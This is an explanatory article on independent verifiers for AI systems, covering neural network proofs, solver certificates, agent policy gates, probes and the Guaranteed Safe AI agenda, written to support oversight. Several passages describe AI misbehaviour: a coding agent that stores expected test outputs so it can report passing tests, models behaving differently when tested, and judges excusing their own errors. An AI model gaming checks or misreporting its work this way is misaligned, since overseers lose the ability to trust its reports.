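# Separate verifiers for AI systems: formal proofs, solver checks, cryptographic proofs and interpretability probes

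## What a separate verifier is and what it can conclude

A separate verifier is a component that accepts or rejects a claim about an AI system without relying on the system's own statements. The claim may concern the system's internal numbers, one of its outputs, or an action it is about to take. Researchers have proposed four main technical kinds: programs that prove properties of a neural network, programs that check an agent's actions against formal rules, cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output, and classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Institutions can play a similar role by reviewing a system before its release.

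### The systems under examination

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network makes fewer mistakes. Programmers do not write the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network picks up patterns from data, and that in an image model early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to faces or objects. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training, so a claim about the weights can cover many inputs, while a reading of activations concerns a single run.

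A language model is a neural network that produces text, typically by predicting one fragment after another. A product such as ChatGPT is a larger system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. A tool-using agent is a language model in a control loop. It receives a goal, then requests tools and reads their results until its output marks the task as finished. Each request is a tool call, a structured message such as "refund 80 dollars on order 1182", which ordinary software executes. In the usual design, nothing outside the loop can reject its output, and Afoud and Wu (2026) object in *VReAct* that one model is left to choose the strategy, choose and format each action, and judge whether the result is good enough.

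### The parts of a verification

Suppose a shop's agent requests a refund of 80 dollars, and the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 dollars. The verifier checks the agent's tool call against a specification, which is the shop's rule written precisely enough for a program to apply. The evidence is whatever information the verifier uses, here the amount in the call and, for refunds above 100 dollars, the record of approvals. The verifier compares the evidence with the rule and returns a verdict of allow or block.

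The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. Even in this small case, it includes the program that does the comparison, the approval records, the translation of the shop's policy into a rule, and the software that stops a blocked call from going through. Afoud and Wu make that last item part of their definition of verification. They require the verdict to bind the agent, because a verdict that the agent may ignore is only advice.

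The verdict also applies only to the rule as written. If the managers meant to forbid ten refunds of 80 dollars to one customer but never wrote that down, the verifier will allow all ten without making an error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes verification, which addresses the question "did I build the system right?", from validation, which addresses "did I build the right system?"

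To verify claims about consequences, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, adds a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Checking that 80 is less than 100 doesn't require a world model, but showing that the agent will never push the shop into a loss would. The guarantee would then hold only relative to that model. Because an error in the model could invalidate the guarantee, the model is part of the trusted base.

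### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true claim, given enough time. Neither property is very useful alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can swap meanings between papers. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as the absence of false positives, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes it as the absence of false negatives. Both descriptions mean the same thing, because *FAME* counts a certified property as the positive result, while the survey counts a detected violation as the positive result.

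In practice a tool often has three possible answers, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists as holds, violated and unknown. "Violated" and "unknown" are very different results. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example of a violation. A function returns its input unchanged, and the claim is that any input within 0.1 of 1 produces an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 refutes the claim, as anyone can confirm.

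For inputs between 0 and 1, the claim that the function x − x never exceeds 0.5 is true, because the output is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each term treats the two x's as separate numbers between 0 and 1. It can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it returns "unknown". This failure to certify the claim is due to the verifier's method and gives no information about the function.

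Tool builders accept such failures because avoiding them is slow. The 2022 survey reports that verifying neural networks is NP-hard. In practice, every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network. Designers therefore usually give up soundness, completeness, or an answer in reasonable time. Early tools for small networks kept soundness and completeness but risked running indefinitely. Many later tools gave up completeness to handle larger networks, because their designers reasoned that a missed proof does less harm than a false one.

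### Why checking can be easier than searching

Many verifiers pass their hardest work to a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", and the assignment has to make every clause true.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also mention numbers, arrays and similar objects. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, focus on a design in which a SAT solver handles the formula's true-or-false structure and specialised theory solvers handle the rest. Given "a > 0 and a < 0", the SAT solver treats these as two unrelated statements and can set both to true. The arithmetic solver then detects that no number satisfies both and adds the clause "not (a > 0) or not (a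 < 0)", which rules out that combination.

To prove a property with a solver, an engineer writes a formula that describes the system, the permitted inputs and the negation of the property. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If no such assignment exists, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the property holds in every case the formula covers.

A formula with 250 variables has about 10⁷⁵ possible assignments, and every known search method takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes how solvers have nonetheless become everyday tools across technology. Checking one proposed assignment takes only a single pass through the clauses. But a safety claim rests on the answer "unsatisfiable", for which there is no assignment to check. The solver can instead supply a certificate, which is evidence for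 its answer that a much simpler program can confirm.

The smallest useful example comes from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a project in which AI agents wrote formally verified certificate checkers. It has two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables, we can try every assignment. Making both false breaks clause 1, making only y true breaks clause 2, making only x true breaks clause 3, and making both true breaks clause 4. This is infeasible for 250 variables, so the certificate uses a different method, which has two steps.

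Step 5 adds the new clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and the checker adds "x" to the list as clause 5. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker reached this contradiction without assuming anything, so the original four clauses cannot all be true together.

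At no point did the checker look for anything. The hints told it which clauses to use and in what order, and all it did was follow them. Suppose a faulty solver had written "1, 3" as the hint for step 5. The checker would assume x false, get y from clause 1, find that clause 3 is already true, reach no contradiction and reject the step. The solver may be buggy or even malicious, and a correct checker still accepts no false refutation. (It may turn down a good one. Philipp treats this as an acceptable price, since it costs coverage and leaves soundness alone.)

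Hints of this kind are fairly recent. Checkers for the older DRAT format have to search for the relevant clauses, while the LRAT format names them. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) recounts this history and notes that checking an LRAT certificate now takes less time than solving the problem with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver.

Checking a certificate can still take a lot of work, because certificates can be very large. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refutation can be exponentially larger than the formula it refutes. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes checking 174 terabytes of certificates for one problem in combinatorial geometry. Storing them was impractical, so the checker read them as the solver produced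 them.

In Czerner and colleagues' method, the verifier does not read the certificate. It sends randomly chosen questions about the certificate to two provers, which are programs that hold it, and rejects the claim if their answers are inconsistent. The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the size of the formula, but soundness becomes probabilistic, with a very small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. In the prototype, the provers also add an overhead of roughly 150 times the running time of an ordinary solver. The guarantee assumes that the two provers do not exchange information, which the verifier cannot check.

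Szeider offers a good test for what belongs in the trusted base. A component belongs there if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, but not if a fault can at most make the check fail. The solver and its certificate therefore need no trust, however large and complicated they are, but the checker does. The program that translates the original question into clauses must also be trusted unless someone proves the translation correct, because a faulty translation may yield a true theorem about the wrong formula.

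### Three senses of independence

Calling a verifier "separate" or "independent" can mean at least three things, and a verifier may have one without the others.

A verifier is separate if it is a different component from the one that produced the work, so a model that rereads its own answer doesn't qualify. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) extends this separation to who owns the verifier. Its design keeps a signed record of every decision to authorise an agent's action, and lets a customer export the record and check it with an independent tool. If the vendor's own systems did the checking, the customer would be relying on the vendor to verify its own conduct.

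Separate information means that the verifier does not depend on the system's account of itself. For example, an agent may report that it ran the tests and they passed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) requires a claim about what happened during a run to point to a recorded tool call and its result, so the verifier checks the log of the test run instead of the agent's summary. Afoud and Wu restrict information by role. A model acting as judge reads the work and the matching part of the specification, but never the transcript of the reasoning that led another model to it.

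Separate errors are the hardest of the three to get. They require a verifier that does not tend to fail on the same cases as the system. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and its verifier misses 10% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 1% of all cases are wrong and accepted. If the verifier has exactly the system's blind spots, it catches none of the errors and the figure is 10%. In the pilot study by Afoud and Wu, the judges were separate components but used the same model that had produced the work, so they quite possibly shared its errors. Philipp acknowledges the same weakness. Nearly all the agents in that project ran on one model, and giving them separate contexts did not make their mistakes independent.

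Replacing the judge with a plain program removes the shared model, but Afoud and Wu note that such a program passes any work that is wrong in a way its rule does not cover.

### Four kinds of verifier compared

In the table below, "proof" can mean either of two guarantees, one stronger than the other. If the assumptions of a logical proof are true, its conclusion is always true. A cryptographic proof leaves a tiny chance that the verifier will accept a false claim. Designers can calculate an upper limit on that chance in advance, and the limit applies even to a dishonest prover, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold.

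A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. It provides statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof even when the probe's measured error rate is low, because that rate comes from test examples and may not hold on inputs unlike them.

Verifiers that give stronger guarantees tend to support narrower claims. According to the Singapore agenda, current formal methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, and it remains unclear how much practical value studying models' internals adds over simpler methods.

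| Kind of verifier | What it reads | What a positive verdict means | Proof or statistical evidence | Model or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a neural network | The weights, a set of inputs and a formal property | The property holds for every input in the set | Logical proof | Model |
| Policy gate (a program that allows or blocks tool calls) | A proposed tool call, the formal rules and any records the rules mention | This call breaks none of the rules | Logical proof, relative to the rules and records | Agent's action |
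| Cryptographic proof of which model ran | A commitment (a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them), the output and a proof | The model with those weights produced this output from the stated input | Proof with a tiny, calculable chance of error | Model: its identity in one run, not its quality |
| Probe | Activations from one run | The score for the unwanted property stays below the alarm threshold | Statistical evidence | Model: its internal state in one run |

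## The argument for a verifier independent of the system

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and supplies ten lists as tests. The agent might write a real sorting program, or one that stores the ten expected outputs and looks them up. Either way, it can truthfully report that every test passes, so a developer who sees only the report cannot tell which program the agent wrote.

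The case for a separate verifier starts from situations like this one:

1. A system that is mistaken, or that training has rewarded for high scores more than for correct work, can produce convincing evidence for wrong work.
2. Checking a result can require less ability than producing it.
3. When the system can influence the outcome of a check, a pass is weak evidence in exactly the cases where the work is wrong.
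4. So the decision to accept the work should rest on a check whose outcome the system cannot influence.

In most designs, the system influences the verifier by supplying the evidence it reads. The argument requires that a false claim fail whatever evidence comes with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which treats a conversation between a person and a language model as a kind of proof, applies this condition to using a second model as the checker. The checker's chance of passing a false claim must stay within a fixed limit, whatever strategy the first model uses.

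A low average error rate doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of the errors in a test set, and all the errors it misses are in long answers. A system rewarded for passing will tend to drift towards long answers, and the 1% rate will no longer apply to its output. Language models used as judges have biases of this sort. They favour answers that are longer, that appear in certain positions in a list, or that the judge itself wrote.

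### Program checking, certificates and proof-carrying code

The argument is older than language models. In 1988 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed a way to check programs without proving them correct, which he developed with Sampath Kannan. Proving that a program is correct on all inputs is often too hard, so a program checker only checks whether it is correct on the input at hand. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, by Mori and Itoh, defines a checker as one that, with high probability, outputs "correct" if the program is correct and "incorrect" if the program's answer is wrong. The checker may run the program on other inputs, without assuming that any of the answers are right.

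The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A program that answers "isomorphic" can supply the relabelling, which anyone can check. The answer "not isomorphic" is harder to support, because it means that no relabelling works.

To check a program's claim that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the claim is true, a correct program answers yes whenever the coin picked G and no whenever it picked H. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no clue about which graph it came from, so any program, however sophisticated, matches the coin only half the time on average. Its chance of matching 20 tosses in a row is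 less than one in a million.

A certifying algorithm produces, with each output, a certificate that this particular output is correct (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011, *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*). LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms, included a test for planarity, meaning whether a graph can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* recounts that the test declared some planar graphs non-planar. After this error, around 1995, LEDA's developers adopted certifying algorithms and rewrote the library's algorithms. By a theorem of Kuratowski, every non-planar graph contains at least one of two small patterns. The new planarity test returns one of these patterns when it answers no, and a layout with no crossings when it answers yes.

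In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck use sorting as an example. A sorting program receives the list 30, 10, 20 and returns 10, 20, 30. As its certificate, it adds the list 2, 3, 1, which gives the input position of each output entry. The checker confirms that the output never decreases, that each entry matches the input at the listed position, and that no position appears twice. A faulty program that returned 10, 10, 30 would have to list position 2 twice, and the checker would reject it. The check takes one or two passes through the lists and works for any sorting program. The checker is short enough that Namjoshi and Zuck proved it correct.

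In their formal definition, a checker V reads an input x, an output y and a certificate w. V is sound if it rejects every certificate whenever y is a wrong answer for x. The lookup-table program from the start of this section can therefore pass a sound checker only on lists that it returns correctly sorted.

Making a program produce certificates can take much less work than proving it correct. For one compiler transformation of about 1,000 lines, a full proof of correctness took roughly 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time. Making the same transformation produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three weeks. However, certificates cover only the runs that happen, so a user may learn at an inconvenient time that the program has failed.

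Proof-carrying code applies the idea to software from untrusted suppliers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the core of an operating system has a published safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must attach a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the supplier and the host both compute a logical formula from the code, and if the formula is true, the code is safe. The supplier has to find a proof of the formula, which may be slow and may need human help. The host only has to check the proof, once, and can then run the code at full speed with no further checks.

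The host does not need a signature or any trust in the supplier. Necula points out that most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and that if a tampered package still passes, its code is still safe. "Safe" here means only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised function that adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy that policy.

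### Language models as checkers of their own answers

When a language model reviews its own answer in plain language, it usually produces no certificate or proof of soundness. Whether the review is useful therefore has to be measured, and researchers have tried to do this in several studies from 2025 and 2026.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) has the cleanest design. It took answers to questions about medical images that were already known to be wrong, from six models on five datasets, and had each model judge all of them. Every judge used the same prompt, started from a fresh context, and was not told which model had written each answer. The statistical analysis controlled for differences in how often judges accepted answers overall and in how hard each model's errors were to spot. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to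 8.53 times higher.

If a judge accepts a hypothetical 30% of comparable errors from other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts about 50% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 79%. Hiding the author's identity and clearing the context did not remove the effect, which suggests that the cause is what the model rates as plausible rather than recognition of its own work.

Other results are more favorable to self-checking. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a second-pass self-check with a signal that takes much less computation, the probability the model gave its answer while writing it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check clearly beat the average probability per word fragment for several models. Elsewhere, its performance varied between models and sometimes between prompts. Much of its advantage also shrank against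 a stronger baseline, the total probability of the whole answer. A self-check may detect shaky reasoning and still miss a fluent but false answer.

Training also improves self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models specifically to verify solutions. They became much more accurate judges of their own work and of other models' work, and they solved problems with less text. This is evidence against the view that self-checking is hopeless, but it doesn't make self-checking a sound basis for accepting answers. The improvement is in average accuracy on typical answers, and the argument above concerns answers that a system produces under pressure to pass.

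Accepting wrong solutions, the verifier error that matters most for safety, may also be the slowest to improve as models grow. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as verifiers on nine datasets, with each model judging its own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. Larger models had higher overall accuracy and rejected fewer correct solutions, but the rate at which they accepted wrong solutions changed less predictably and often rose with size. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could miss this increase.

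### Can a weaker verifier check a stronger system?

The argument so far depends on the premise that checking an output can require less ability than producing it. If that were false for advanced AI, each system would need a verifier at least as capable as itself, and the problem would then be whether to trust the verifier.

The evidence on language models as judges of informal work is discouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check difficult, open-ended mathematics step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest verifier of the three leading 2025 models the paper examined closely (the others were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All three found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in the other two models', and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. The stronger verifiers also had trouble recognizing correct work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted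 92.86% of its own correct responses but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. Newer models would score differently, but these results fit the expectation that as a system improves, its remaining errors become harder for a weaker verifier to find.

For claims with a formal statement, theory shows that a verifier can need far less computing power than the system it checks. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed how to rewrite a very broad class of computations so that checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of their size. A computation a billion times longer then takes only slightly longer to check. Adi Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs, which Namjoshi and Zuck cite, covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution would take an astronomical amount of time. For all of these problems,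 a verifier with modest computing power can check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power by asking random questions.

A weak verifier can check a strong system when the claim is exact and the system can give its reasons in a form the verifier can process mechanically. Many claims don't allow this. For example, a route that visits every point in a graph exactly once is a short certificate that such a route exists, but nobody knows of a certificate that is always short for graphs with no such route. Some true claims have certificates that no general method can find. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify a machine-learning model whose task has no precise specification, and most tasks language models do lack one. Theoretical work also shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, an outside filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch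 every harmful exchange.

The premise therefore holds for only some claims, and the practical question is how much of AI safety can be expressed as such claims.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues. It argues that AI systems in critical roles should carry guarantees comparable to those society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing cannot provide them. OpenAI's staff and testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

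Their design combines a world model, written here as m, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier computes a limit on how often the system, following its policy π (its rule for choosing actions), will break the specification. In its basic form the guarantee reads:

P(violation | π, m) ≤ δ

In words, if the system follows π and the world behaves as m describes, the probability of a violation is at most δ. A formal proof that violations never happen is the special case δ = 0. The world model may also include a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, in which case the bound must hold for every possibility in the set. The proposal ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. A sound bound of the form above is level 9.

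The m in the formula is easy to overlook. For example, a warehouse robot might travel at 4 metres per second with a sensor that detects obstacles 3 metres ahead. In the world model, the floor is dry and the brakes slow the robot by 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 16 / 8 = 2 metres, so it stops in time whenever the sensor works. In the model, the sensor also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing each obstacle, so the probability of a collision over 1,000 encounters with obstacles is at most 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. The verifier proves this bound correctly.

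Suppose that one encounter in 200 happens on a wet floor, where the brakes are half as effective. The stopping distance there is 16 / 4 = 4 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle. The probability of at least one collision over 1,000 encounters is then 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99%, even though the 1% bound is still a theorem about the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses this in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1/200 and n at 1,000, that probability is about 0.7%, which is nearly worthless as a guarantee. Keeping it at 99% would require an ε of about 1/100,000. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience of the warehouse, and the guarantee then depends on the empirical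 evidence that the proposal set out to improve on.

A more cautious model allows any braking rate between 2 and 4 metres per second squared instead of assuming a dry floor. The verifier must then cover the worst case. At 4 metres per second the proof now fails, but at 3.4 it succeeds, because the robot stops within 2.9 metres on every floor in the range. The robot is slower, but the guarantee no longer depends on knowing where the floor is wet. It still depends on every floor allowing a braking rate of at least 2, which a patch of spilled oil might not.

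### Objections about the physical world, and the replies

Critics of the proposal, some with long experience of formal methods, doubt that it would work for the dangers that motivate it. They point out that proofs are about symbols, and that even the best existing examples do not guarantee physical outcomes. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the program's design, but not the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer that ran the program. Self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash, despite enormous investment and an obvious market for such proofs.

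The difficulty grows with the complexity of what the model must describe. One of the proposal's examples is a system that screens DNA sequences and confirms that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do to a person would seemingly require simulating the virus and the body together over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, artificially simple cell.

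Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state. In 2024, Google researchers and their colleagues mapped about one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and still needed human correction. If a guarantee about persuasion or disinformation depends on the state of people's brains, nobody will have the data to start the calculation.

Defenders reply that a model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. The warehouse model with a range of braking rates is sound without anyone measuring the floor on a particular day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating human behaviour similarly, by requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in a broad class. This answers the objection about starting data wherever a range is enough, but wide ranges can make it impossible to prove any useful action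 safe. A chatbot's effect on its users is a hard case, because a class of human reactions broad enough to be safe would probably include someone who reacts badly to almost any sentence.

Another reply is that engineers can choose what to verify. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, yet programmers routinely write programs that provably do, by writing them with the proof in mind. Safety engineers could likewise design systems to be provably safe and choose specifications that they can feasibly prove. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses a fixed list of known pathogens does not require simulating a human body, though it offers no protection against a pathogen missing from the list. A robot's main controller can remain a neural network that nobody understands if a simple backup controller can always bring the robot to a safe stop. The proof then only has to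 show that the robot never enters a state from which the backup could not recover. The proposal adds monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when the two diverge.

This seems to me the strongest of the replies, but it narrows the proposal to cases where the designer controls the machinery and can say in advance what a safe state is. The proposal offers much less protection against an AI system that causes harm through people, or through equipment that nobody designed for verification.

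*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outsiders can dispute them. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe. The paper further argues that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every path that leads to harm, while a planner needs only one path to succeed and can correct course along the way.

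### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest practical attempt at this agenda is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will run until the end of 2027. Its original goal, close to that of the 2024 paper, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

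The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to fund a dedicated team to train specialised ones when the needed abilities would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is now director, and Dalrymple is technical adviser. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million set aside for training specialised models into open-source tools for modelling and proof. In it, she also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and she makes society's resilience to AI-enabled harm the nearer-term goal.

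ARIA accordingly cancelled a planned second round of funding for projects that control physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion. One of these is on pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its models. The new funding, £22 million, goes to eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software that contains AI agents.

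Critics could fairly read the shift as support for their view, since software is where formal proofs already work. ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress, and it still lists energy grids and clinical trials as possible later applications. Dalrymple's case for proofs over tests applies to the coding agent and its ten lists. A small, trusted proof checker is much harder to fool than a test suite because the agent has to prove its program correct for all inputs, which is impossible for a program that only stores ten answers.

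## Proving properties of a neural network

Testing a neural network shows how it behaves on the tested inputs, but guarantees nothing about the rest. For example, a computer stores a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker can raise or lower each number by one, or leave it unchanged, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² versions of the photograph, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, and a person could hardly tell them apart. A few million random tests will usually find no errors, but an attacker who can follow the network's calculations needs only one misclassified version and may still find it.

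Formal proof is useful because it covers all 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions at once. The property here is local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers prove it more often than any other property of neural networks, partly because stating it requires only an input, a distance and the decision to preserve.

### How a network becomes a set of constraints

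Most networks that researchers verify use a simple unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The unit's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is a linear equation. If a is the unit's input and b is its output, one of two cases must hold:

- a ≥ 0 and b = a
- a ≤ 0 and b = 0

These conditions, one pair for every unit, describe the network in the solver's formula. The rest of the formula specifies the permitted inputs and negates the claim.

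Once we pick a case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves those quickly. But each unit doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can usually skip most of these because many units receive only positive or only negative inputs across the whole region, but no known method can always do so.

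Verification is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode SAT formulas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that do this with a single layer of ReLUs. In one possible encoding, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x or not y" becomes the unit ReLU(y − x). This unit outputs 1 when x is 0 and y is 1, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other three. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to zero only if the assignment satisfies every clause. To rule out fractional inputs, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

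These outputs can then all be zero together exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every SAT formula quickly. Because we can also check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, like SAT.

Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early landmark. It extended a method for linear problems so that the solver could temporarily leave some ReLU conditions unmet, repair them one at a time, and split a unit into its two cases only when repairs kept failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original proof attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools solved all 186 of these problems when the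 2026 competition reused them with a limit of 116 seconds each.

### Bounds and branches

Today's leading tools first compute limits on what the network can output, and split units only where the limits are too loose. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose the claim is that y is at most 1. (It is true, because y is the absolute value of x.)

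The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks a range for each unit. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The bound is loose because the method ignores the fact that the two units cannot both be positive. Splitting the region at x = 0 takes this into account. If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the region, so the claim holds.

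Linear bound propagation proves the same claim without a split. It bounds each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these two bounds, the x terms cancel and leave 1. In a deep network, the verifier works layer by layer until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input.

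We can choose the lower line, because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below a ReLU. Suppose we want to prove that y is at least 0. With slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) step by step to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

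Sometimes even the best slopes give a bound that is too loose. For y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½), on the same interval, the true maximum is ½, but the best lines prove only that y is at most ¾. To prove that y is at most 0.6, a verifier therefore has to split, and it splits the first unit at x = 0. On the left half, both units output 0, so y is 0. On the right half, the first unit equals x exactly, and a slope of ½ for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second unit.

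This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, discards every branch where the bounds prove the claim, splits a unit or the input range in the remaining branches, and repeats. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops α,β-CROWN, which runs the procedure on graphics processors to bound many branches at once. The β refers to a method for including the conditions from earlier splits when computing the bounds. If time runs out while branches remain, the verifier returns "unknown".

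### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools and placed α,β-CROWN first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150 points.

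| Tool | Answered "holds" correctly | Answered "violated" correctly | Total solved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
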